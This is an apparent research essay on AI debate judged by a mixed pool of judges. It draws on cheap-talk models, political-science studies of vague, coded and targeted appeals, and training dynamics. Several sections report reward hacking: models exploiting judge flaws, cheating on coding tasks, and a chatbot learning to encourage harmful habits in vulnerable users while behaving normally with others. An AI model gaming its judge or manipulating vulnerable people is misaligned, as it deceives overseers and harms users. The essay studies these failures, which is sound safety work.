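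Addressing two listeners at once can also make a speaker honest when neither listener could alone. Suppose the speaker knows how a coin landed and always wants the first listener to bet on tails and the second to bet on heads. If the coin landed heads, the speaker gains 10 by lying to the first listener or 20 by telling the second the truth. If it landed tails, the speaker gains 20 by telling the first the truth or 10 by lying to the second. When both listeners hear the same message, the truth therefore gains the speaker 10 more than a lie, whichever way the coin landed.

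In general, honest talk is credible in public if the speaker's total gain from honesty across both audiences isn't negative in any state. So if each audience would get the truth in private, both will also get it in public.

In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov (2010) had 48 Princeton students play these games with the payoffs above. Where honesty wasn't credible, the theory predicted that messages would be true about half the time and that listeners would believe them about half the time.

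| | Truthful alone with first listener | Truthful alone with second listener | Truthful in public | First listener believed public message | Second listener believed public message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subversion | 97% | 72% | 80% | 22% | 69% |
| One-sided discipline | 96% | 72% | 92% | 97% | 17% |
| Mutual discipline | 43% | 63% | 94% | 95% | 92% |

The speakers responded to a second listener in the direction the theory predicts, although they were more honest than predicted in the subversion game. The listeners did worse. In the one-sided discipline game, speakers told the truth 92% of the time, but the second listener believed them only 17% of the time. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these players saw their own conflict with the speaker and ignored the other listener. Listeners made fewer mistakes with practice and improved fastest in the games they found hardest.

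A mixed pool of judges probably wouldn't discipline debaters like this by itself. The disciplined speakers had more at stake in one state than in the other, or gained when a listener got the answer right. A debater with an assigned side gets the same reward for a win whatever the truth is. In the rent example, suppose 60% of judges own property in the centre and 40% rent. If judges believed whatever they heard, the debater defending the ban would say that rents will rise, true or not, because that wins over the owners. Its incentive to lie would disappear only if the judges were split exactly evenly, and even then it would have no incentive to tell the truth.

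Sometimes a speaker does best by saying nothing. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who has decided which of two employees to promote but wants both to stay. Each will stay as long as she thinks she has a decent chance, so the boss keeps quiet. Similarly, if owners already expected rents to rise and renters expected them to fall, a debater defending the ban would do well not to mention rents, though its opponent might bring them up anyway.

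### Where debate differs from the models

Real judges don't update by Bayes' rule. A Bayesian judge who knew that both sides could use needless jargon would ignore it, but rhetorical devices did sway the people in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Duboscq and de Gournay relax the assumption a little by letting receivers choose with some randomness. With two options, their receiver follows the same logistic curve as the judges in the earlier word-count model. If we apply their formula to the prosecutor example with the noise level from their plots (0.1), the prosecutor's best investigation leaves incriminated defendants about 62% likely to be guilty instead of 50%, and the conviction rate drops from 60% to about 44%. Noisy judges therefore get clearer evidence. But the model doesn't include a bias that a debater could exploit, so it can't predict when an appeal to a shared weakness would beat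 an honest argument.

Debaters also can't commit to a rule. Kamenica (2019) notes that Bayesian persuasion gives the sender more power to commit than other models of communication do. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* covers intermediate cases, where the report sometimes follows the announced rule and is sometimes whatever the sender wants, and the receiver can't tell which. A trained debater follows a fixed policy, but the judge doesn't know the policy, and further training would change it towards whatever wins.

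How much this matters depends partly on the mix of judges in the pool. In the three-voter example with equal shares, the debater has no reason to break its rule, because "not A", "not B" and "not C" each win two thirds of the judges. If the shares were 50%, 30% and 20%, "not C" would win 80% of the judges and "not A" would win 50%. The debater would then want to say "not C" even when C was true, and judges who realised this would stop believing that message.

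The biggest difference is that a debater has an opponent. A debater who says "not C" when the true state is A relies on nobody mentioning that B is also false. If the opponent can prove that B is false, for example by quoting a document, only one voter remains in favour. The proposal then fails, and a randomly drawn judge accepts one time in three instead of two times in three. If the opponent can only assert that B is false, the judge has to decide whom to believe, and the outcome is harder to predict. Economists have models of rival senders, and Sapiro-Gheiler shows that some share the mathematical form of the worst-case problem. But in those models, each sender generates its own evidence and can't rebut the other's.

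In *Bayesian persuasion*, a post that applies the model to persuasive AI, Tadepalli expects that in most real cases nobody could list the possible states of the world. A debate about a car ban, for example, doesn't come with three states and a table of payoffs. These models are therefore better for showing what could happen with a mixed pool than for predicting how often a particular argument would win.

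## When does an argument written for several audiences at once succeed?

A hedged appeal has to work on several judge types with the same words, and there are at least three ways to write one. In the car-ban debate, the debater could use vague wording and promise to keep the centre "open to everyone who needs it". A trade-minded judge may then think of delivery vans and an access-minded judge of disabled drivers. The debater could also use coded wording and say that the ban will put "more eyes on the street". To most people that means more passers-by, but readers of the urban writer Jane Jacobs will recognise her phrase for what keeps a neighbourhood safe. Or the debater could give each type its own reason by listing busier shops, cleaner air and permits for people who can't walk far.

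Most of the evidence on how people respond to such appeals comes from politics. No published experiment appears to compare the three forms in AI debate, so applying this evidence to debaters requires inference.

### Vague wording

In theory, vagueness helps when different listeners interpret the same words in their own favour. Bräuninger and Giger (2018) argue in *Strategic Ambiguity of Party Positions in Multi-Party Competition* that parties have a reason to avoid clear platforms if vague messages attract votes from different groups.

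In *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, Tomz and Van Houweling (2009) tested how 1,001 American adults respond to vague candidates. Participants marked their own view of government services on a seven-point scale, from a large increase to a large decrease, and then chose between two invented candidates. One candidate took an exact position. The other was vague, for example promising to decrease services without saying by how much, which left three of the seven points open. Half the participants saw the candidates' party labels, and the other half saw only letters.

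Participants also chose between pairs of precise candidates, one of whom stood at the middle of the range that the vague candidate had left open. Making that candidate vague raised their vote share by 0.8 percentage points without party labels (95% confidence interval −2 to 4) and by 2.1 points with them (0 to 4). So on average, vagueness did not reduce a candidate's vote share and may have raised it slightly.

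Participants read vague statements generously only when they already had a reason to like the candidate. When they guessed a vague candidate's position, they placed a candidate from their own party 0.32 scale points closer to their own position than the middle of the range. They showed no clear bias towards candidates without a party label or against candidates from the other party. Vagueness raised a candidate's support by 5.3 points among members of the candidate's own party but did not raise it among members of the other party.

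Judges who already lean towards a debater's answer are therefore the most likely to read a vague claim generously. The debater wins most of their verdicts anyway, so vagueness would mainly prevent losses among them.

Undecided judges may still prefer a vague argument. Participants who stood exactly midway between the two candidates chose the vague one 64% of the time when there were no party labels. This is probably the closest case to a debate between opposing answers. But when both candidates centred on the same position and differed only in vagueness, just 32% of participants chose the vague one.

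Some of this tolerance for vagueness may not carry over to arguments. Even when the precise candidate agreed with them exactly, 25% of participants chose the vague one (again without labels). Tomz and Van Houweling suggest that people may see vague candidates as flexible. Flexibility is useful in someone who has to govern, but it's hard to see why it would make a claim about car bans more convincing.

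Other studies found less benefit from vagueness. *Party ambiguity and individual preferences* (2018) used election data from eight Western European democracies and found that people, especially those interested in politics, liked ambiguous parties less. Tomz and Van Houweling warn that survey data can exaggerate this effect, because people learn more about the candidates they already like. But Simas also found little benefit in an experiment. *Medicare for All, Some, or None?* used Kamala Harris's unclear position on healthcare in the 2020 presidential race. Ambiguity gave her little or no advantage over two leading Democratic rivals, and with some participants it hurt her against Elizabeth Warren.

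Whether an ambiguous argument succeeds seems to depend a lot on what the rival offers. *Varieties of Ambiguity* (Nasr, 2023) reports experiments on European integration with about 22,000 people in 14 countries. Ambiguity helped a party when no competitor offered a popular policy, and backfired when a competitor explicitly agreed with the voter. A debater's opponent can't agree with every judge in a mixed pool, so vagueness should be safer there than before a single known judge.

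Writing one argument for several audiences may be riskier on moral questions. According to Illinois State University, the political scientist Kerri Milita found that a candidate's clarity matters most on social and cultural issues that touch people's core values.

People may also become vague unintentionally. Joshi and Wakslak (2013) argue that speakers use more abstract language when they address many people instead of one, partly because a large audience leads them to take a universal perspective. An AI debater could learn the same style from reward alone, since each detail it leaves out is one less thing for some judge to reject.

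### Coded wording

Coded wording depends on one group knowing something that the others don't. In *Mixed Messages* (Fleming and Darley, 1991), high-school students recorded videos about the locations of secret meetings and which of two objects they preferred. Some of the videos had to mislead one audience while passing the truth to another. The viewers were the other speakers, the speakers' friends and parents, and adult strangers. The students used hand signals and teenage slang, and got their hidden messages to the intended viewers without the unintended viewers noticing.

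People who try to show different things to different audiences at once can be overconfident that they will succeed, as *When Social Worlds Collide* (van Boven, Kruger and colleagues, 2000) describes. For a debater in training, its win rate would partly correct such overconfidence.

A hidden message doesn't necessarily persuade anyone. In May 2006, 402 American Pentecostals watched Mike Reynolds, a fictional candidate for Congress, give a short speech about compassion. In one version, Reynolds spoke of "wonder-working power" in the goodness of the American people, a hymn phrase that George W. Bush had used in the 2003 State of the Union address. Another version was openly religious, and a third had no religious content. A religiously diverse national sample watched the same speeches. The table gives average ratings on five-point scales for Pentecostals who knew the phrase and members of the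 national sample who didn't.

| Speech | Pentecostals: impression | Pentecostals: would vote for him | Others: impression | Others: would vote for him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded | 3.94 | 3.51 | 3.61 | 3.21 |
| Openly religious | 3.73 | 3.42 | 3.44 | 3.03 |
| Not religious | 3.47 | 3.27 | 3.66 | 3.35 |

The coded speech did better than the openly religious one with both groups. Among the others, the open version did the most damage with people who thought politicians already talked too much about religion. But when the analysis included Pentecostals who didn't know the phrase, the coded speech no longer had a statistically significant effect on Pentecostals' willingness to vote for Reynolds (p = 0.14).

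The others were also slightly less willing to vote for him after the coded speech than after the plain one (3.21 against 3.35), although the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, Pentecostals who know the hymn would have to make up about 37% of a pool before the code raised the pool's average willingness to vote for him. They would have to make up about 10% before it improved the pool's average first impression of him.

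A group may even resent coded appeals. *When Do Voters Reward Overtly Religious Appeals?* (2023) argues that when people see the divide between religious and secular voters as dangerous, religious voters prefer open appeals, because they don't want a politician who also placates the other side.

### A list with a reason for each group

When a debater lists reasons openly, each judge also reads the reasons meant for the others. There is good evidence that people can dislike an appeal aimed at somebody else, but that evidence comes from appeals to a single group, not from lists of reasons for different groups.

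*When Pandering is Not Persuasive* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2011) reports an experiment in which 2,500 Americans read about Williams, an invented candidate for the House of Representatives. The description gave his party, Democratic or Republican, and a promise to "work hard on behalf of" the middle class, unions, Latinos or religious conservatives. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to vote for him. About a third chose "not sure", and the analysis excluded them.

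The promise to the middle class did best overall whichever party Williams belonged to, averaging near 50, while most of the narrower promises averaged about 30. Union members and Latinos showed no clear preference for the promises aimed at them, though the sample contained few of either. Only born-again Christians clearly responded to the promise aimed at them, and only when Williams was a Republican.

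In the study's regression estimates, the Republican, Williams, did about 23 points better among born-again Christians when he made a promise to religious conservatives instead of the middle class, and about 30 points worse among everyone else. The promise to religious conservatives would therefore do better overall only in a pool that was more than about 57% born-again Christian. The study's sample was 32% born-again Christian.

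The published version, *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2013), reports several experiments and reaches much the same conclusion, that voters who get the wrong message penalize the candidate enough to cancel the gains from targeting. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Barack and Mitt, take note*, Latinos rated the candidate about the same after a message for Latinos as after a generic one, while other people rated him about 25 points lower. Hersh estimates that a quarter of the people whom campaigns target as Latino don't identify that way. With those figures, sending the Latino message to everyone targeted as Latino would lower the average rating by about 6 points.

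Kang (2024), in *The Effects of Targeted Campaign Messages on Candidate Evaluations*, showed 1,137 American adults messages based on a real campaign's emails and television ads. A message meant for different voters could help the candidate as well as hurt him, so the penalty isn't universal.

In a debate, the penalty for a listed reason is probably smaller than 25 points. "Permits for anyone who can't walk far" describes an effect of the ban, whereas a candidate who promises to work for Latinos is announcing whose side they are on. A trade-minded judge can easily be indifferent to the permits without feeling shut out. Hersh and Schaffner conclude that voters seem to prefer appeals to broad principles and collective benefits, and a debater can phrase most reasons that way.

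Competitive debaters have a similar problem when a panel mixes experts and lay judges. They often know who the judges are, but still have to give all of them the same speech. Experts can follow a fast speech with many short arguments, and often treat an unanswered argument as conceded. Lay judges tend to get lost in such a speech. Coaches usually advise debaters to speak at the lay judges' pace, make fewer arguments and explain the jargon, but keep the clear numbering that experts rely on for their notes. With three judges, some debaters instead give up on persuading one and address the other two, which fits the earlier arithmetic for fixed panels. This is coaching custom, not experimental evidence, but it suggests that long lists of arguments suit only some judges.

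### Fitting a list into 150 words

Every reason in a list takes words away from the others. In the earlier word-count model, the first words on each concern were worth the most, so debaters covered all three concerns. That may be too kind to lists, because a reason that is only a few words long can be too thin to persuade anyone. Suppose instead that a judge's chance of accepting the debater's case depends on the words spent on that judge's concern as follows (the numbers are invented):

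| Words on the judge's concern | 0 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance | 40% | 60% | 70% | 72% | 75% |

The pool is again 50% trade-minded, 30% health-minded and 20% access-minded, and the debater has 150 words. If it uses all of them on trade, it wins 0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 40% = 57.5% of debates. If it uses 75 words each on trade and health, it wins 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%. If it uses 50 words on each concern, it wins 60%. The debater therefore does best by arguing from trade and health and leaving out access, the smallest group's concern.

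With these numbers, a third reason never helps. Two reasons win 70% − 30% × *s* of debates, where *s* is the smallest group's share. The smallest of three groups can't have a share above one third, so two reasons always win at least 60% of debates, which is the rate for three reasons. Giving only one reason would be best if the trade-minded group were more than six times the size of the health-minded group.

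In a longer speech of 300 words, however, debaters win more often with three reasons of 100 words each (72% of debates) than with two reasons of 150 words each (68%). So a tight word limit pushes debaters to address the larger groups of judges instead of giving a reason for every group.

Success depends mainly on how far a brief mention of a reason persuades the judges it is meant for. If a few words about permits were enough to satisfy judges who care about access, the debater could easily add them to any speech. The detail needed probably varies by judge, and an experiment could measure it by shortening each reason until those judges stop accepting it.

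A general argument doesn't have this problem, because every judge can use all 150 words of it. If the bus argument reached the 75% level with every type, it would beat any of these lists.

### What happens when the opponent replies

In AI debate, the opponent reads the same transcript and can attack a hedge directly, whereas candidates in survey experiments don't answer each other. No experiment seems to have measured how well such attacks work against each form of hedging, so the outcomes below are mostly predictions.

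An opponent can put a vague debater in a difficult position by asking for a definition, with a short question such as "Who counts as needing to drive into the centre?" If the debater answers, judges who had imagined something better may withdraw their support. If it doesn't, the question remains unanswered in the transcript.

Rogers and Norton's *The Artful Dodger* reports four experiments on speakers who answer a different question from the one they were asked. Listeners often failed to notice when the two questions were similar. They noticed more often when the question stayed visible during the answer, and they rated the speaker more negatively when the researchers guided them to detect dodges. A judge who reads a written debate can look back at the question, and an opponent with another turn can point out that it wasn't answered.

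Many judges may never notice that a claim is vague unless they are prompted to look for vagueness. In the University of Mannheim's *How Much Ambiguity Can Democracy Handle?*, political scientist Roni Lehrer describes preliminary survey results in which voters often missed empty phrases but tended to recognise contradictions and deliberate silence. The voters said they wanted clear statements, but they often liked vague ones as long as they didn't notice the vagueness.

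Some vague claims would survive a request for a definition. If the debater can answer "disabled drivers and morning deliveries", both groups get what they had imagined, and the vague wording was only shorthand. If shopkeepers had pictured customers' cars and health-minded judges had pictured no cars, no definition can satisfy both. So asking for a definition does the most damage when the vague wording was hiding a real conflict.

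If a debate allows new claims in the last speech, the last speaker has a reason to make them vague, because the opponent can't reply.

An opponent can point out a code only if it notices the code. The parents in Fleming and Darley's experiment didn't know the teenagers' slang, but two debaters are often copies of the same model, so the opponent usually knows whatever the debater knows.

Exposure might then turn coded wording into an open appeal. The ratings of Mike Reynolds give a rough idea of how that would affect support. Compared with the plain speech, the openly religious speech raised Pentecostals' willingness to vote for him by 0.15 points and lowered everyone else's by 0.32. Pentecostals would have to make up about 68% of the pool for the open appeal to raise the pool's average willingness, compared with about 37% for the unexposed code. The real effect of exposure could be larger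 if judges also dislike being the target of a code, or smaller if they don't believe the accusation.

Judges may not believe an opponent who complains that a claim is coded. *Countering Implicit Appeals* (2015) used two survey experiments to test how a candidate can respond to a rival's coded racial attack. Calling the attack racial gave mixed results. Giving a credible justification for the criticised behaviour worked more consistently. A debate opponent might likewise do better to answer the substance of a coded claim than to complain about the code. Against "more eyes on the street", it could ask for evidence that car-free streets have less crime, a request every judge can follow.

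**The opponent can point out that two reasons conflict.** If a debater promises both clean air and generous permits, the opponent can reply, "If permits are easy to get, the cars come back. If they're hard to get, people who can't walk far stay out." This reply takes about 25 words and damages both reasons. Lehrer's early results suggest that judges would readily see the conflict.

A contradiction that nobody attacks may do little harm. In Nasr's experiments, two-sided statements and vague ones both did better than changing position or only attacking rivals. A debater can also defend some positions that look contradictory. Nasr's example of a contradictory stance is the British Labour party's offer of a choice between staying in the EU and leaving with a "sensible deal", but letting people choose between two outcomes is a consistent policy, and a debater could defend it as one. Clean air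 and permits are also compatible if few drivers qualify, so the debater can answer the attack by saying how many do.

If the reasons don't conflict, the opponent has to refute them one at a time. Suppose a refuted reason leaves its judges at 40%, as if the debater had never mentioned their concern. The speech about trade and health then falls from 64% to 49% if the opponent refutes the trade reason, or to 55% if it refutes the health reason, so the opponent should usually attack trade first. A speech with only the trade reason would fall to 40% if that reason were refuted. A refuted general argument would also fall to 40%, because all the judges relied on the same claim.

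Listing several reasons therefore protects a debater from losing everything to one good reply, but it can also reward weak reasons if the opponent runs out of words before answering them. That is a drawback for AI debate as a method, which works in the example of Bali and the passport because the dispute narrows to one point that the judge can check.

### When a list is the honest way to argue

Whether a city should ban cars depends partly on how much trade, air quality and access matter, and judges can disagree about that without any of them being wrong. A debater who explains how the ban would affect all three gives every judge something relevant to the decision. If the debater discusses only trade because half the pool cares most about it, the other half learns less. Covering all three can also change what a judge cares about, since a judge focused on trade may not have thought about the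 air outside schools.

This defence is weaker for questions of fact. Who committed a burglary doesn't depend on who is judging, so a debater shouldn't need a different answer for each judge. But judges can have different doubts about the same answer. If one doubts the motive and another doubts the timeline, a speech that addresses both doubts is better than one that addresses only one of them.

One way to tell an honest hedge from a manipulative one is to imagine that every judge knows why each part of the speech was included. A list of compatible reasons would lose little of its persuasive force. A vague phrase would still work if one definition suited every judge. Coded language would lose its advantage with outsiders, although the Pentecostals' ratings suggest that its intended audience would still prefer a speech that made the appeal openly to one that left it out.

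The reasons also have to be true. A promise of "permits for anyone who can't walk far" will please judges who care about access, whether or not the city plans to issue any. In training, a false promise counts against the debater only if the opponent checks it and the judge believes the opponent.

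## Which appeals does training find first?

The earlier comparisons of win rates assumed that the debater could pick any argument. In training, a debater earns reward only for speeches it produces. If it never makes a general argument, it can't learn that general arguments win, and it may settle on a worse kind of argument that it already makes often.

### How often a model tries a trick and how often it works

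Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted before training which of a judge's flaws a model would exploit first. For each pattern of answer that can fool the judge, they multiplied how often the model already produced it by how often the judge wrongly accepted it, and called the product exposure. If 2% of a model's answers follow a pattern and the judge wrongly accepts half of those, the exposure is 0.01, meaning 1% of the model's answers earn an undeserved reward through that pattern.

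Lyu and colleagues' experiment used maths problems rather than debates. A small language model answered the problems, and a judge model decided whether each answer matched the correct one. The researchers tracked 14 patterns of worthless answer that judge models sometimes accept, such as stray symbols or a bare assertion that the answer is right. The small model produced these only 19 times in 174,760 answers on its own, so the researchers first trained it briefly on examples of all 14. They gave some patterns more examples than others and rotated the amounts across three versions of the model, so that a pattern common in one version was rare in another.

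They then did 36 training runs with seven judges, including three control runs with a model that hadn't seen the examples. The model began to exploit at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of those runs and was the model's most common pattern in only 2. In 5, it was neither the most accepted nor the most common. In six more runs, the examples included only two patterns, one more common and the other more readily accepted, and the model exploited the one with higher exposure first every time.

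The judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether the model would exploit it. The model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one run out of three.

These results come from one small model and from patterns the researchers made artificially common. A larger model might find patterns that nobody has listed.

Exposure is useful for comparing patterns within a run, but less so for predicting when exploitation will begin under different training settings. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 runs in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks. A model that cheated more at the start sometimes took longer to reach the point of cheating in half its answers, and repeated runs with the same settings differed too. Ordering the problems from easy to hard made the cheating worse. With a better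 schedule for the same problems, Deng and colleagues could train 96.6% longer before cheating took over.

### Why exploits start on hard questions

In Lyu and colleagues' 36 runs, the model began exploiting the judge only on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in problem difficulty. In seven of these pairs, the model exploited the judge on the hard problems but not the easy ones, and the reverse never happened.

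The training method probably explains this. The model answers each problem eight times, and the algorithm compares each reward with the average of the eight. If the judge accepts a share q of the answers, each accepted answer gets a credit (its "advantage") of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones. An accepted answer was therefore worth more on hard problems (1.7 to 2.0) than on easy ones (0.7 to 0.8).

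If researchers trained debaters in the same way, a debater would get more credit for each win the less often it won. The credit would be 1.87 at a win rate of 20% and 0.47 at 80%. The debater defending the wrong answer probably loses more often. If it won 20% of debates and its opponent won 80%, training would reinforce its successful tricks four times as strongly as its opponent's.

### When a better trick takes over

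Exposure predicts only which pattern takes hold first. In six runs, including the follow-up tests, another pattern took hold later, and the judge always accepted it more often than the first one. In three of those runs, the later pattern had replaced the first by the end of training.

Early in a run, a trick only has to beat the model's ordinary answers. As it spreads, it raises the average that every answer has to beat, until only a pattern that judges accept more often can spread further. That pattern can spread only if the model produces it at least occasionally. In one run, the model had stopped producing the better-accepted pattern, and the original trick persisted.

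A pattern's early lead tends to grow, because each reward makes the pattern more common and so brings it more rewards. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls such dynamics "rich-get-richer".

### From one judge to a pool

Each of these runs had a single judge. The obvious extension to a judge pool is to average the acceptance rate over the judge types, which gives the win rate W(a) from the earlier formula. If f(a) is the share of speeches in which the debater uses appeal a before training, then

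exposure(a) = f(a) × W(a)

No published experiment appears to have tested this version.

Suppose a debater uses pattern X in 2% of its speeches. X persuades 80% of the judges in a group that makes up 30% of the pool, but only 5% of the rest. Its average acceptance is 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275, so its exposure is 0.02 × 0.275 = 0.0055. Pattern Y appears in 1% of speeches and persuades half of the judges in every group, so its exposure is 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005. By this measure, training finds X first, although only a minority of judges tends to reward it. Y can overtake X later because its average acceptance is higher (0.50 against 0.275), provided the debater hasn't stopped using Y.

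X's lead is small enough that chance could reverse it. A more systematic reason for doubt is that an appeal spreads only if it wins more often than the debater's other speeches. In one follow-up run, exposure favoured a pattern that the judge accepted 30% of the time, but the judge also accepted 26% of the model's ordinary answers, and the pattern never spread.

Lyu and colleagues therefore also tried a score that subtracts the normal acceptance rate q. The score is f(a) × (W(a) − q), multiplied by a factor that is the same for every pattern in a run. It also ranked the right pattern first in all 12 runs and was slightly better than exposure at separating the patterns that models exploited from those they didn't. It ranks X above Y only if the debater normally wins less than 5% of its debates. If the debater normally wins more than 27.5%, X does worse than the debater's ordinary speeches,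 and training should discourage it. So an appeal to a minority as narrow as X's would get started mainly on questions where the debater nearly always loses.

Two evenly matched debaters each win about half the time. The table combines the win rates from the earlier pool with two judge types and invented starting habits for a debater that wins half its debates overall.

| | Share of speeches before training | Win rate | Lead over the 50% average | Share × lead |
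|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority appeal | 8% | 60% | 10 points | 0.8 |
| Hedged appeal | 20% | 62% | 12 points | 2.4 |
| General argument | 4% | 65% | 15 points | 0.6 |

The hedged appeal has the highest score and the general argument the lowest, although the general argument wins most often. It seems plausible that hedging has a head start, since chatbots tend to cover several considerations in one answer. Once most speeches use hedged appeals, the debater wins about 62% of the time, and a general argument wins only 3 percentage points more often than that. Detecting a 3-point lead takes roughly 25 times as many debates as detecting a 15-point lead, and by then the debater may have almost stopped making general arguments.

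Varied training might help the general argument catch up. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reasoning about what earns reward can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. By analogy, training against a varied pool might make an appeal that works on every judge type more common, even if the debater rarely used it at first. This would apply to appeals that exploit a weakness all the judges share as much as to general arguments.

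Trainers would also have to decide whether the eight attempts at a speech each get a randomly drawn judge or all share one. Suppose the debater's ordinary speeches win 10% of the time with the group that likes X and 40% of the time with everyone else, or 31% overall. If each attempt gets its own judge, X does worse than average and earns a credit of about −0.06 per speech. If the attempts share a judge, the algorithm compares each win with the debater's usual win rate with that judge. Because ordinary speeches rarely win with the group that likes X, a win there earns so much credit that X averages about +0.03, and training slightly reinforces X even though it lowers the debater's win rate.

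### When something gives the judge away

An appeal that only some judges like would be far more useful to a debater who could save it for those judges. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training can teach a model to target people in this way.

In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3 8B on feedback from simulated users who told a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling or drinking. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the habit. The model could read a short profile of each user, and the profiles of these vulnerable users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while behaving normally with everyone else.

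The clue can be unrelated to the weakness. In one version, the profiles differed only in that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to use this clue faster than it had learned to use the hints about gullibility. Hiding the judge's name from a debater may therefore not be enough. If doctors judge all the medical questions, for example, the topic reveals the type of judge.

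A model with no clue about which users are vulnerable would have to treat everyone alike. Suppose a harmful reply pleases 90% of vulnerable users and 5% of the others, while a sensible reply pleases 60% of both groups. The harmful reply gets more reward only if at least 65% of users are vulnerable. If 2% are, it pleases fewer than 7% of users overall, and training should get rid of it. Williams and colleagues likewise expect that only tricks that work on average will succeed with paid annotators, about whom a model usually knows nothing.

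Their experiments don't quite test this. In one, vulnerable users and the others began with identical messages, but their later messages could reveal which group they were in. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others. In another, the opening messages differed only subtly, and the model struggled to tell the users apart in one turn but did so easily in two. Half of the users in these experiments were vulnerable, so neither shows what happens to a trick that works on only 2%.

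No later study appears to have trained a model on a small vulnerable minority without any clues. The closest evidence from real users comes from Meta, where Han, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*) pooled chatbot users' reactions and trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart emoji. Training the chatbot partly on these predictions raised the rate of hearts by up to 28%. When training put too much weight on hearts, the chatbot also started repeating sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation.

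Such a sign-off works without knowledge of the individual user, as the argument about averages predicts. But the reward model could use up to ten turns of conversation, so this isn't a clean test. Users also left hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, so the few who did had a large influence on what the chatbot learned.

A debater may also have beliefs about judges in general. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI used documents to teach models the preferences of their grader and of another party, such as their developers. Versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in its reinforcement learning followed the grader's preferences more often in coding tests. vigji looked for the same effect in the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find it (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026), so it may depend on the model or its training.

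A debater with this tendency wouldn't need to recognise its judge. If it had read that most judges in the pool trust confident experts, it could sound like a confident expert from its first practice debate. It would then make such appeals more often at the start of training, which would also increase their exposure.

### What a learned judge rewards when raters disagree

In practice, a learned judge would probably decide most training debates. Suppose its training data records which of two speeches a rater preferred, but not who the rater was or the reason for the choice. The standard method gives each speech a single score and fits the scores so that the difference between two of them predicts how often raters choose one over the other. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that with enough data, and if raters compare every pair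 equally often, these scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule.

An option's Borda count is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a randomly chosen option:

B(a) = (1/n) Σ_b P(a rater prefers a to b)

Here n is the number of options. The sum includes a itself, which counts as a tie and contributes 1/2.

One of their proofs uses an example with three options, which could be three speeches. The table shows how much each group of raters benefits from each option.

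| | Speech 1 | Speech 2 | Speech 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% of raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% of raters | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average benefit | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Speech 1 has by far the highest average benefit, and 60% of raters prefer it to either alternative, so its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.57. Only 40% of raters prefer Speech 2 to Speech 1, but 90% prefer it to Speech 3, so its Borda count is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.60. The learned judge therefore scores Speech 2 highest.

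With a randomly drawn human rater as the judge, Speech 1 would beat Speech 2 in 60% of debates. The learned judge scores Speech 2 higher, so a debater trained on its scores would switch from a successful majority appeal to a speech that most raters consider second best. Speech 1 would score higher if the data didn't include Speech 3, which hardly anyone wants. As with cycles, a learned judge that reads both speeches together can avoid this problem.

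Comparisons also leave out how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot with mostly well-off users, who would slightly rather not read about grants for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, although a minority badly needs to know about them. A better training method can't reliably fix this using the same comparisons. Suppose half of the raters gain 3 from a speech and the other half lose 1, compared with an alternative worth 0 to everyone, so the average benefit is +1. If half gain 1 and half lose 3 instead, the average is −1, but the raters still split evenly and the comparisons look the same. The learned scores follow average benefit when the disagreement among raters is similar for every option.

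Raters could also manipulate the scores. If the 60% who like Speech 1 best falsely ranked Speech 2 last, Speech 2's Borda count would fall to 0.40 and Speech 1 would come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that a reward model should predict a range of scores for each option instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that raters disagree for reasons missing from the data. They tried this on a dataset that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, then tested the results on 187 pairs of replies to harmful requests, where one chatbot had complied and another had refused. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher in 25% of pairs. Using the low end of each predicted range as the score reduced this to 13% in the better of two versions, which had 66% accuracy on helpfulness, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

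A debater trained on cautious scores, which drop when judges disagree, would have less reason to use an appeal that persuades most judges but that a minority strongly dislikes. An appeal to a weakness that all the judges share could still score well, because judges who make the same mistake don't disagree.

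## Does a varied pool remove weaknesses that judges share?

Drawing from many judges works best against errors that only one or a few of them make. Exploiting such an error brings reward only when the debater draws a judge who makes it, while exploiting a weakness common to all the judges brings reward in every debate.

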